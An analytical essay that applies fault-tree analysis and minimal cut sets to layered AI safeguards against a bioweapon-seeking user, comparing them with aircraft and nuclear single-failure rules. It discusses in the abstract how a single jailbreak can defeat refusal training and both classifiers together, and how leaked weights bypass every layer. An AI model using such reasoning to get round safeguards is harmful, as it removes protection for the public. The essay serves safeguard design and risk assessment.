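# Cut-set order and single points of failure in layered AI safeguards

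## AI safeguards in layers, and what it takes for them to fail

Companies that offer large AI models to the public put several safeguards between a user and a dangerous answer, and argue that the answer gets out only if every safeguard fails. Reliability engineering, the study of how systems break down, has an exact way to check such claims. Engineers list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident. The number of failures in a cut set is its order. A cut set of order one is a single point of failure, which can cause the accident by itself however many safeguards there are.

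The cut-set order equals the number of safeguards only if the safeguards share no dependencies and nobody can bypass them.

### One request, four layers

Suppose a user who wants to make a biological weapon asks a chatbot for help with one step, such as growing a particular pathogen. The chatbot runs on a hosted model, which people can reach only through its developer's service, unlike an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run at home. The developer has four safeguards, or layers. The safeguards against one particular harm together make up a stack.

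In refusal training (R), the developer trains the model before the request arrives, until it tends to decline requests of this kind. Methods vary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly and reason about what is safe before they answer. A model trained this way can use the whole conversation, so an earlier message that reveals the user's purpose can make it more likely to refuse a later one. The weakness of refusal training is that the same network both refuses and answers, so a prompt that changes how the model interprets the request can also change whether it refuses.

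The input classifier, I, is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scores only the user's text for signs of a forbidden subject. A high score can lead to a milder response than blocking the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the model from replying at all.

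If the request passes, the output classifier, O, scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. This helps when a harmful request looks innocent. A user can disguise a request for laboratory steps as a scene from a novel, but the classifier may still detect those steps in the reply.

Account monitoring, M, covers many conversations from the same account. It can detect a user who has split one project into thirty harmless-looking questions, a pattern the other layers could easily miss. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may then act against the account. But monitoring is usually too late to block a particular answer, because the user has already read it by the time anyone closes the account.

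Because M acts late, whether it counts as a layer depends on how the harm is defined. If the harm is a single bad answer, M cannot prevent it, and the stack has three layers. If the harm is that an attacker gets all the help a weapon project needs over weeks of questions, closing the account in the second week might well prevent it. The rest of the example uses the second definition, where the harm is that an attacker gets from the model the detailed help needed to make a biological weapon.

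Real developers have more tools than these four. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five practices: filtering the training data, post-training (which includes refusal training), monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. Evaluations help the developer decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, but unlike the other four practices, they don't block requests.

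### The multiplication argument

Engineers call stacking protections this way defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines it as having multiple protections, so that safety holds even when some fail. It connects the idea with the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which every slice has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The paper's case for using defence in depth in AI is that no single technique guarantees enough safety. The phrase also heads *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own safeguards.

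The numerical case is short. Suppose each of the four layers misses 1 dangerous attempt in 10. (The figure is invented, and generous or harsh depending on the layer.) Then all four together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 attempt in 10,000. Four mediocre safeguards add up to a very good one, and a fifth would cut the figure by another factor of ten. Nobody has to build a single filter that catches 99.99% of attempts.

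The sum assumes independence: that a miss by one layer tells you nothing about whether the next layer will miss as well. Without that assumption the correct product is

P(all miss) = P(R misses) × P(I misses, given that R missed) × P(O misses, given that R and I missed) × P(M misses, given that R, I and O missed)

and the 1-in-10 figure fixes only the first factor. If the attempts that fool R are exactly the ones that fool everything else, the other three factors are all 1. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is then 1 in 10. That is a thousand times worse than the multiplication promised, yet each layer tested alone would score exactly as before.

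Attackers also raise the chance of failure, because they do not choose their attempts at random. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects phishing emails. An attacker whose first 100 attempts fail learns from them before making the 101st, so a model that treats the attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. The example concerns repeated attempts against one defence, but the point also applies to several defences, since a patient attacker looks for a request that gets past all of them.

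*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it calls rarely justified. One of its examples is an AI system's skill at successive steps of a cyberattack, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Accounting for these correlations is difficult partly because the number of pairs grows quickly. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have forty-five. Four safeguards have only six pairs, but someone still has to measure how correlated each pair is.

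### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers can also use a fault tree to look for shared weaknesses before they have any numbers. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. The terms below follow the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) wrote for NASA.

The accident at the top of the tree is called the top event. It needs a precise definition, or the rest of the tree will analyze the wrong failure. "The cooling fails" is too vague. If cooling requires two of three pumps to start and run for twelve hours, then the top event is that at least two of the three pumps fail to start or to keep running for that time. The basic events at the bottom are failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Gates join the levels. The output of an AND gate happens only if all its inputs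 happen, and the output of an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

The handbook advises building the fault tree myopically, by looking only for the immediate causes of each event. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and the analyst joins these two causes with an OR gate. The analyst should ask why no water is reaching the tap only after this step, rather than starting with the water company.

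Suppose a cellar floods unless it is pumped out, and it has two electric pumps. Either can do the job alone, but both run off the same power feed.

```
Cellar floods
└── OR
    ├── power feed fails
    └── AND
        ├── pump 1 breaks
        └── pump 2 breaks
```

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. "Power feed fails and pump 1 breaks" is a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because the cellar would flood even if pump 1 worked. In a minimal cut set every event is needed, so preventing any one of them prevents the accident. The cellar has two minimal cut sets. One is the failure of both pumps, which has order two. The other is the failure of the power feed, which has order one, so the feed is a single point of failure. Large trees need Boolean algebra to find the minimal cut sets, but this tree is small enough to find them by inspection. A householder who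 counted only the pumps would wrongly conclude that a flood takes two failures.

The loss of the power feed is also a common-cause failure, in which several protections fail from one cause. This one is easy to spot because the analyst can follow the cable, but others are harder to see. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about cut sets made up of identical parts, such as a group of identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect or sensitivity to the environment can disable them all. If both cellar pumps came from the same bad batch, the tree above would not show it. The analyst would have to think of the bad batch, add it under the OR gate as a separate basic event, and record it as a second single point of failure.

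Order is useful where failure rates are poorly known, because it can be counted without knowing any probabilities, but for the same reason it does not measure risk. Suppose that in a given year each pump breaks with probability 1 in 10, independently, and the power feed fails with probability 1 in 1,000. The cellar then floods about ten times as often because both pumps break as because the feed fails, even though the pair of pumps has the higher order. Identifying the feed as a single point of failure shows the householder that a third pump on the same feed would not protect against a power failure.

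### From missiles to AI

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace work in the early 1960s. Analysts of the Minuteman nuclear missile drew just three, for an unintended programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, and found that these gave them an overview of the whole system. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme produced such a low probability of bringing astronauts home from the moon that NASA abandoned quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The first large-scale application, according to Jackson and colleagues, was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It paired fault trees with event trees, which work in the opposite direction, from an initial mishap forward through each safety system that might stop it. The nuclear industry adopted the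 methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

AI researchers have begun to propose fault trees. Touzet and colleagues review the classical techniques one by one and recommend fault trees for finding minimal cut sets, which analysts could then prioritise for mitigation and numerical estimates. Their sample top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They suggest it could result from convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. The sketch has no brackets, and the cut sets depend on where one puts them. On one reading, the fakes have to combine with one of the other three events, so every cut set has order two. On another, amplification by recommendation algorithms is enough to cause the top event by itself.

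Jackson and colleagues list fault trees alongside event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others) and two other formats, and report no consensus on which suits which kind of AI risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with the mature practice of other safety-critical industries.

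The main doubt is whether analysts can list every way a system might fail. Classical risk assessment, Jackson and colleagues point out, assumes that they can do this in advance. That largely holds for a valve with known operating limits, but a language model takes in whatever anyone types, its decision logic is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Some of the workshop's participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, since they cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal, but admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

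This is a serious objection to trusting a probability at the top of an AI fault tree, but a weaker one to trusting the count of failures needed to cause the harm. No fault tree is complete. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Adding an overlooked route to the harm can lower the smallest order or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. So if an unfinished tree contains a real single point of failure, finishing the tree will not remove it. A tree whose smallest cut set has order four deserves more suspicion, because the analyst may have missed a smaller one.

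The simplest tree for the chatbot has a single AND gate, with the failures of R, I, O and M beneath it. It has one minimal cut set, of order four. This is the nominal order, which counts the layers as if they shared nothing. The actual order is the lowest order of any minimal cut set after the analyst has added shared causes and ways around the layers, so it may be less than four. For the cellar, the nominal order was two and the actual order was one.

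## How minimal cut sets and their order are worked out

The single AND gate leaves out two ways the chatbot's safeguards could fail. An attacker may find one jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats refusal training and both classifiers at once (J). Or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may leak (W). Anyone who has the weights can run the model themselves, without classifiers or account monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Analysts add J and W to the drawing, then turn it into algebra to find out how these events change the cut sets.

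### Trees as algebra

Boolean algebra deals with events that either happen or don't. In engineers' notation a plus sign means OR and a dot means AND. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where an underwater camera films fish waiting at a closed lock. Members of the public who see a fish can ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock's operator can also watch the camera feed. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish:

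lock stays shut = electricity fails + (public misses · operator misses)

This small tree has five cut sets. Electricity failure is one and the pair of misses is another. The other three consist of electricity failure plus one or both of the misses, so they aren't minimal. Analysts can discard them because the tree is coherent, meaning that further failures never repair a system that has already failed. Any tree with only AND and OR gates is coherent, but some real systems are not. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014), a survey of more than 150 papers, gives the example of a failed safety valve that leads to an explosion only if the pump is still working.

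Three rules do most of the work:

- X · X = X
- X · (Y + Z) = X · Y + X · Z
- X + X · Y = X

The first rule counts an event once, however often it appears. The second multiplies out brackets, as in school algebra. The third, absorption, deletes every set that contains a smaller one. For example, "the electricity fails, or the electricity fails and the public misses the fish" covers the same cases as "the electricity fails".

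### Expanding the chatbot's tree

With J and W added, the tree looks like this:

```
Attacker gets the detailed help
└── OR
    ├── W: the weights leak
    └── AND
        ├── refusal training defeated (R or J)
        ├── input classifier defeated (I or J)
        ├── output classifier defeated (O or J)
        └── M: account monitoring misses the attacker
```

R, I and O now stand for failures that each layer suffers by itself. J appears in three places, but it is one event. Written out, the tree is

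T = W + (R + J) · (I + J) · (O + J) · M

where T is the top event.

The usual way to expand such an expression is MOCUS ("method of obtaining cut sets"), which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972. Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, calls it probably the most famous algorithm for this task. The analyst starts with the top event and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. The method is based on the observation, given in PTC's software documentation page *Qualitative Analysis*, that OR gates increase the number of cut sets and AND gates increase their size. On paper, an OR gate splits a row into several rows, while an AND gate puts its inputs side by side in the same row.

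The OR gate at the top gives two rows, one with W alone and one with the AND gate. The AND gate then becomes a single row with four entries: (R or J), (I or J), (O or J) and M. Each bracket doubles the number of rows, so three brackets turn this row into eight. With W, that makes nine:

```
W
R  I  O  M
R  I  J  M
R  J  O  M
R  J  J  M
J  I  O  M
J  I  J  M
J  J  O  M
J  J  J  M
```

Removing repeats shortens the last row to J, M. The six rows above it that contain a J all contain both J and M, so absorption deletes them. Three minimal cut sets remain:

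- {W}
- {J, M}
- {R, I, O, M}

The actual order is one, rather than the nominal four. Even if the developer could rule out a leak, the lowest order would be only two.

It is easy to miss a non-minimal set when deleting them by hand. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, works through a teaching example with nine candidate sets, including {B1, B2, B5}. The memo deletes two sets that contain this one but leaves in two others, {B1, B2, B5, B6} and {B1, B2, B5, B7}, so it ends with seven sets instead of five. Leaving in extra sets is not dangerous, because they are real ways to fail and only clutter the list.

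A good check is to draw an equivalent tree in a different form. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, explains that equivalent trees for the same top event have the same minimal cut sets. An analyst who thought of the jailbreak first might have written T = W + M · (J + R · I · O). Multiplying out the bracket gives the same three sets.

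Giving one event two names is a more dangerous mistake. Suppose three teams each analyze one layer and label the same jailbreak J1, J2 and J3. The expansion again gives eight rows besides W, but now no event repeats within a row and no row absorbs another. All eight sets have order four, and the pair {J, M} no longer appears. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that when one failure has two names under an AND gate, the calculation treats a single failure as a double one. They advise agreeing on names before building the tree, because renaming events in a finished tree is difficult and tends to introduce errors.

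The jailbreak also has to be in the tree. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, list three ways to handle common causes. The analyst can add each cause as its own basic event, add one basic event that covers several causes, or leave them out of the tree and adjust the probability afterwards. Lundteigen and Rausand suggest that the last option may suit complex systems. It may be adequate for estimating a probability, but it doesn't change the cut sets, so finding their actual order requires putting the common causes in the tree.

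Large trees need software. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that the number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events. Many programs therefore look only for sets with few events or drop the least probable ones. A binary decision diagram instead turns the tree into a chain of yes-or-no questions, each about one event, and efficiently gives the exact probability of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues still want the cut sets, because these show which combinations a designer would have to break up.

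### Path sets

The same algebra can also find what has to go right. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event doesn't happen. To find the path sets, the analyst swaps every AND gate for an OR gate and every OR gate for an AND gate, replaces each failure with its absence, and works out the minimal cut sets of this dual tree. For the chatbot there are four:

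- {W, M}
- {W, J, R}
- {W, J, I}
- {W, J, O}

The attacker fails if the weights stay put and monitoring works. The attacker also fails if the weights stay put, no shared jailbreak exists and at least one of R, I and O holds. W is in all four sets because it is a single point of failure, and safety can't be guaranteed while any such failure remains possible. M is in only one, so the developer can stay safe without monitoring, but only if no shared jailbreak exists.

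### Adding the probabilities

Suppose that, over one attacker's whole project, each layer fails with probability 0.1, J has probability 0.02 and W has probability 0.001. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that all six events are independent, so the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events.

| Minimal cut set | Order | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
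| {W} | 1 | 0.001 | 32% |
| {J, M} | 2 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 65% |
| {R, I, O, M} | 4 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 3% |
| Sum | | 0.0031 | |

The multiplication argument gave a rate of 1 success in 10,000. The tree gives about 31 in 10,000, and only one of those comes from the route included in the multiplication.

{J, M} contributes the most to the total, although {W} has the lower order. Adding a fifth layer that the same jailbreak defeats would cut the smallest product to 0.00001 but reduce the total by only about 3%. Halving the failure probability of monitoring would reduce the total by about a third, because M is in both of the higher-order sets.

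W is slightly unusual in the list because a leak serves every attacker. Across a thousand projects, {J, M} would let through about two on average. {W} would let through one on average, but that average comes from a 999 in 1,000 chance that no attacker benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all do.

Adding up the products counts some cases twice, such as when the weights leak and a jailbreak also works. The double counting makes almost no difference here, since the exact answer is 0.003096. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the sum accurate to within about 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. The sum becomes less accurate as failures become more common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true probability is 0.65. The exact calculation is therefore the better choice for safeguards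 that fail half the time.

Working up the tree gate by gate, without finding the cut sets, gives too low a probability for this branch because it treats J as three independent events. R or J defeats refusal training with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118, and the probability is the same for each classifier. Multiplying the three figures together, and then by 0.1 for monitoring, gives about 0.00016. The correct answer is 0.0021, about thirteen times higher. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an extreme case in which both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate-by-gate method gives 0.01 when the correct answer is 0.1.

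Vesely and colleagues give an older example in which a motor runs too long if a relay sticks and three timers all fail to cut the power. If one fault can stop all three timers, what they call the "ostensible quadruple" is effectively a double.

### Order and probability

An analyst can count a cut set's order without knowing any failure rates, so some safety requirements depend only on order. Vesely and colleagues note that requiring that no single component can bring down the system is the same as forbidding cut sets of order one.

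They are more cautious about using order as a guide to risk, and say that ranking cut sets by size gives "only a general indication of importance". The ranking works as a rough guide because reliable parts seldom fail. If each component has about a 0.001 probability of failing, the probability is about one in a million for a pair and one in a billion for a triple. A difference of one in order then outweighs most uncertainty about the individual parts.

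In the handbook's pressure-tank example, a pump fills a tank, and a pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full. If the switch sticks, a timer should stop the pump after 60 seconds. But both stop it by releasing the same relay, so if the relay's contacts jam shut, the pump keeps running until the tank bursts. With the handbook's illustrative failure rates, the relay accounts for 86% of the risk and a defect in the tank itself for 14%. The three cut sets of order two contribute less than 0.1% each. Students who work the exercise tend to trace the burst tank directly to the pressure switch, and so miss the relay.

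For AI safeguards, the gap between orders is likely to be much smaller. At the invented rate of 0.1, each extra layer lowers the probability only tenfold, and a fairly common event such as J can easily offset that reduction. At 0.5, each extra layer only halves the probability. Order is a rougher guide to risk for a stack of unreliable classifiers than for a set of reliable valves.

Ranking cut sets by order can be badly wrong. For example, the event in a cut set of order one might have a probability of one in a billion, while each event in a cut set of order three has a probability of 0.5. The three failures coincide with probability 0.125, which makes the set of order three 125 million times more likely. A developer who spent money on removing the single point of failure first would waste it.

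I trust the arithmetic here more than the premise that somebody knows the one-in-a-billion figure. Stamatelatos and colleagues call system probabilities of that size "fictitious" and say they generally show that the analyst has missed likelier ways for the accident to happen. They put the chance of a meteoroid or other catastrophe destroying the earth at about the same level. A developer who says a single point of failure is acceptable because it is so improbable needs better evidence for that probability than if the accident also required a second failure.

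The handbook's design for a sealed sample container shows that the benefit of raising a cut set's order depends on how improbable the added event is. Several seals each fail once in a thousand times, and the probability that they all fail independently is about two in a billion. But debris could spoil all the seals together, with an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000, and this common cause accounts for practically all the risk. The designers then consider adding a special tape to keep the debris away. Debris could then spoil the seals only if the tape also failed, so the order of this cut set rises from one to two. But the tape fails 1 time in 10, so the risk drops only tenfold, to one in a million.

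### Choosing the top event

Order also depends on which event the analyst puts at the top of the tree. For a crewed launch, NASA could choose loss of the crew, the vehicle or the mission, and Stamatelatos and colleagues expect the trees to differ even for the same rocket. The choice also determines how widely the analyst has to look for causes. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, an analyst investigating a telephone bell that is too quiet to hear from another room need hardly look beyond the telephone itself, but static on the line may require checking as far as the poles in the street.

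The running example counts the harm as done once an attacker has all the detailed help. The endpoint could instead be earlier, at a single dangerous answer, or later, when people are hurt. The later endpoint adds steps the attacker must complete, such as building the weapon (B) and using it successfully (D). Suppose these steps have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which are again invented numbers.

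| Top event | Minimal cut sets | Lowest order | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives one dangerous answer | {W}, {J}, {R, I, O} | 1 | 0.022 |
| The attacker gets all the detailed help | {W}, {J, M}, {R, I, O, M} | 1 | 0.0031 |
| People are harmed | {W, B, D}, {J, M, B, D}, {R, I, O, M, B, D} | 3 | 0.00031 |

The safeguards are the same in every row, but the jailbreak is a single point of failure when the earliest top event is used, and there is no single point of failure when the latest is used. A company could therefore get a more reassuring number by choosing a top event further from its product.

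One can argue for the latest top event because harm to people is what everyone wants to prevent, and because an attacker with perfect instructions may still botch the laboratory work. But B and D differ from a failed classifier, since the attacker is trying hard to bring them about and the developer has little control over them. Their probabilities also depend on earlier events. In an example of a fuel leak that leads to an explosion, Stamatelatos and colleagues define each event given the earlier ones: a leak occurs, it is big enough to explode given that it has occurred, and it ignites given that it is big enough. By the same rule, B has to mean that the attacker builds the weapon given that the model has already supplied the detailed help. Better help may bring that probability closer to 1, and an event with a probability near 1 raises the order of the cut set but adds little safety.

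A tree for harm to people also needs routes that don't involve this chatbot, such as the attacker getting the same help from a skilled accomplice or another company's model. These routes belong in a tree about biological weapons, but they don't show whether this developer's safeguards work. The better top event for judging safeguards is the last point at which they can still make a difference, which here is the attacker getting all the detailed help from the chatbot.

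### How finely to split events

The analyst also has to decide where to stop at the bottom. "The weights leak" is one event in the tree, but for a thief it may be several steps. Suppose the thief has to get into the company's network (N), obtain the keys that decrypt the weights (K), and copy out a very large file without setting off an alarm (A). Replacing W with N · K · A gives

- {N, K, A}
- {J, M}
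- {R, I, O, M}

and the actual order goes from one to two. If N, K and A each have probability 0.1 and are independent, their product is 0.001, the same as W had before. The risk hasn't changed at all, but the single point of failure is gone from the list.

Lumping events together has the opposite effect. Replacing R, I and O with a single basic event, "the technical safeguards fail", would reduce the order of the cut set from four to two, even though the four layers share nothing. If any one of outside theft, insider theft or accidental publication can cause W, splitting W into those three events replaces one cut set of order one with three. The lowest order stays the same, but the developer now has three single points of failure.

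The order of a cut set means little without a rule for when to stop splitting events into their causes. Vesely and colleagues suggest stopping at failures for which data exist, since finer detail, such as the molecules in a telephone, is unnecessary. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a similar rule, with the maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty", but they make an exception that matters here. The analyst should keep splitting when an event may not be independent of others in the tree, for instance because two systems share a power supply.

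For the stolen weights, the analyst asks what N, K and A have in common. Perhaps one administrator can log in to the network, read the keys and switch off the alarm. Then bribing that administrator or stealing their password causes all three failures, and the analyst has to add it to the tree as a separate event. The tree again has a cut set of order one, but this one is more useful than "the weights leak" because it identifies someone whose powers the company could divide. If a proper search finds no such common cause, the company has some grounds to claim that a leak takes three failures.

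The working reply to both objections is to fix the top event before counting, split events until they have separate causes, and publish the full list of minimal cut sets along with the order. Two companies can compare their stacks only if they used the same top event and about the same level of detail. The list matters more than the order, because a reader who sees only "order two" can't tell whether the pair is a jailbreak with a monitoring failure or two burglaries on the same night. The list also lets readers dispute individual entries.

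Whether causes count as separate remains a matter of judgement, since any two safeguards in one company share at least the company. Vesely and colleagues offer a more systematic way to search for common causes. The analyst lists categories of possible common causes, such as manufacturer, location, maintenance and energy source, and labels every basic event in each category. A computer can then find the minimal cut sets whose events all share a label. People still have to decide which of these sets matter, which Vesely and colleagues call the most difficult and time-consuming step.

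For AI safeguards, the categories might be the underlying model, the source of the training examples, the written policy and the staff with access. An analyst should flag any cut set in which even two events share a label. Vesely and colleagues look only for a cause that triggers every failure in a cut set, because nothing less brings down the system by itself. In {R, I, O, M}, for example, the first three layers might all have learned from the same collection of harmful requests, while monitoring relies on patterns of account use. Their test would not flag this set, even though a weakness in that collection could reduce its order from four to two.

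## Rules against single failures in aircraft and nuclear plants

Regulators of large aircraft and nuclear reactors have written requirements on cut-set order into their rules. To apply those rules, they had to decide what counts as one failure, which is also the hardest part of determining cut-set order for AI safeguards.

### Two tests for aircraft

The US rule for the systems on airliners and other large planes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, revised it in *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024). The rule grades failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane. Such a condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure.

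"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all planes of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A hazardous condition, the next grade down, may be about a hundred times as likely, and the rule has no single-failure test for it. The rule therefore bans cut sets of order one only where the top event is catastrophic.

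The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of the plane's systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that a plane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, so each had a limit of one per billion hours. This limit rests on two rough estimates, and the regulators never applied it to single failures, which they thought should not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

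A separate ban is useful partly because nobody can check such a figure for a single part. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. If the catastrophe requires two independent failures in the same hour, each part can fail about once in 32,000 hours and the pair will still meet the target. The same fleet would have about 95 failures of each part every year, enough to measure the failure rate. The ban on single failures therefore pushes designers towards claims they can test, although they still need separate evidence that the two parts fail independently.

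The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability alone, even for multiple failures. It warns in its guidance that failure rates are seldom precise, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A single-failure test is not enough, because a pair of unreliable backups would pass it. Early aircraft designs had to meet only a single-fault or fail-safe standard. As designers added more functions that a plane could not safely lose, the FAA began attaching probabilities to system failures in 1982 so that the added systems would not lead to more catastrophes.

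### What counts as one failure

The FAA's guidance defines a single failure as any failure, or set of failures, that the applicant cannot show to be independent. The loss of two hydraulic pumps therefore counts as a single failure, with no credit for redundancy, until the manufacturer shows that no plausible cause would disable both.

The guidance describes several searches for hidden connections. One checks the plane zone by zone for equipment that could damage its neighbours or that a single maintenance error could affect. Another takes outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and traces everything they might break. A third looks for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect supposedly separate parts.

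Applicants can leave out a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, and they may not use a probability calculation to argue this. Some single failures, such as an engine rotor bursting out of its casing or a flight control jamming, also fall under other rules. For most jams, the manufacturer must show that the plane can still land safely, and that any further failures that would prevent this have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less.

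### When one failure has already happened

When a cut set has order two, a plane can survive the failure of either part only while the other works. If a backup valve sticks in March and nobody notices until June, the plane spends three months one failure away from disaster. An unnoticed failure like this is called a latent failure. The conditional order is the order that remains once a named event is assumed to have happened, which is one in this case because the valve has already stuck.

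According to the FAA, the earlier US rules did not prevent it from certifying a plane with this weakness. The 2024 revision deals with it under the name "catastrophic single latent failure plus one". It applies when two failures together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that:

- further fault tolerance, such as another backup or a monitor that reveals the hidden failure, is impractical;
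- once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability that later failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less;
- for each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the latent failures it could combine with add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The one-in-a-billion test still applies, so a design cannot use both allowances in full. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure can occur at most about once in a million hours. If the second failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent one's probability can be at most a tenth of its limit.

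The probability of a latent failure is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the hours between checks. An example in the FAA guidance applies this to a plane whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The example's fault tree has seven minimal cut sets, in which A marks an active failure (one that occurs during the flight) and L marks a latent one.

| Minimal cut set | Order | Catastrophes per billion flights | Latent-plus-one rule |
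|---|---|---|---|
| {A001, L001} | 2 | 1.0 | Fails: L001 has a probability of 4 in 1,000 |
| {A002, L003} | 2 | 0.5 | Fails: too much risk once L003 is present |
| {A004, L003} | 2 | 0.25 | Fails for the same reason |
| {A004, L005} | 2 | 0.25 | Passes |
| {A002, A005} | 2 | 0.125 | Does not apply: no latent failure |
| {A003, L004} | 2 | 0.002 | Passes |
| {A002, L001, L002} | 3 | 0.1 | Does not apply: three failures |

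The seven figures add up to about 2.2 catastrophes per billion flights, or 0.9 per billion flight hours. The design meets the overall target but still breaks the rule, because a fleet-wide average doesn't show the risk on planes that are already flying with a failure.

The two faults need different fixes. L001 occurs about four times per million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. Checking every 250 hours would bring its probability down to the limit. More frequent checks would not help with L003, whose probability is already 1 in 100,000. Once L003 has occurred, A002 and A004 would cause a catastrophe at a combined rate of about three per 100,000 hours. The manufacturer would need more reliable parts or a design in which a catastrophe requires a third failure.

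L001 also appears in the last cut set, where its high probability breaks no limit because the catastrophe takes three failures. The FAA's first draft was stricter and would have limited the probability of every significant latent failure to 1 in 1,000 between inspections, unless the manufacturer showed that to be impractical. Garmin, an aircraft electronics maker, objected that the limit would apply even to a latent failure that needed three, four or more others to do harm. The FAA agreed to apply the limit only to pairs of failures. For larger cut sets, manufacturers must still eliminate latent failures where practical or shorten the time they stay hidden, unless the system meets its safety targets with the latent failure assumed present.

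### The single-failure criterion in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators ask whether a plant's safety systems can handle an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, with one of their own parts out of action. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a review for Canada's nuclear regulator, compares how different countries apply this test. The analyst assumes that the accident has broken whatever it would break, and that any failures the plant's tests could not detect have also happened. The analyst then adds one more failure, along with everything it causes in turn, and the safety system must still do its job. An unintended start-up also counts as a failure.

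In cut-set terms, the criterion requires a conditional order of at least two, given the accident and the undetectable failures. A reactor with two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it alone, meets the criterion. But if one pump is disassembled for maintenance when the pipe breaks, the conditional order is one, so plants have to limit how long safety equipment can be out of service.

Some components are exempt from the single-failure analysis, mainly passive ones such as pipes and tanks, which work without moving or switching on. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard, a designer can leave out the failure of a passive component after showing with high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the accident would not affect the component. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guideline for emergency cooling systems, designers should consider single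 failures of active components and, during the long period of cooling after an accident, also passive failures in fluid systems.

US nuclear rules also allow a probability argument that the FAA would not accept. Under the NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A*, designers don't have to protect equipment from a broken pipe whipping around if approved analyses show that the pipe is extremely unlikely to break.

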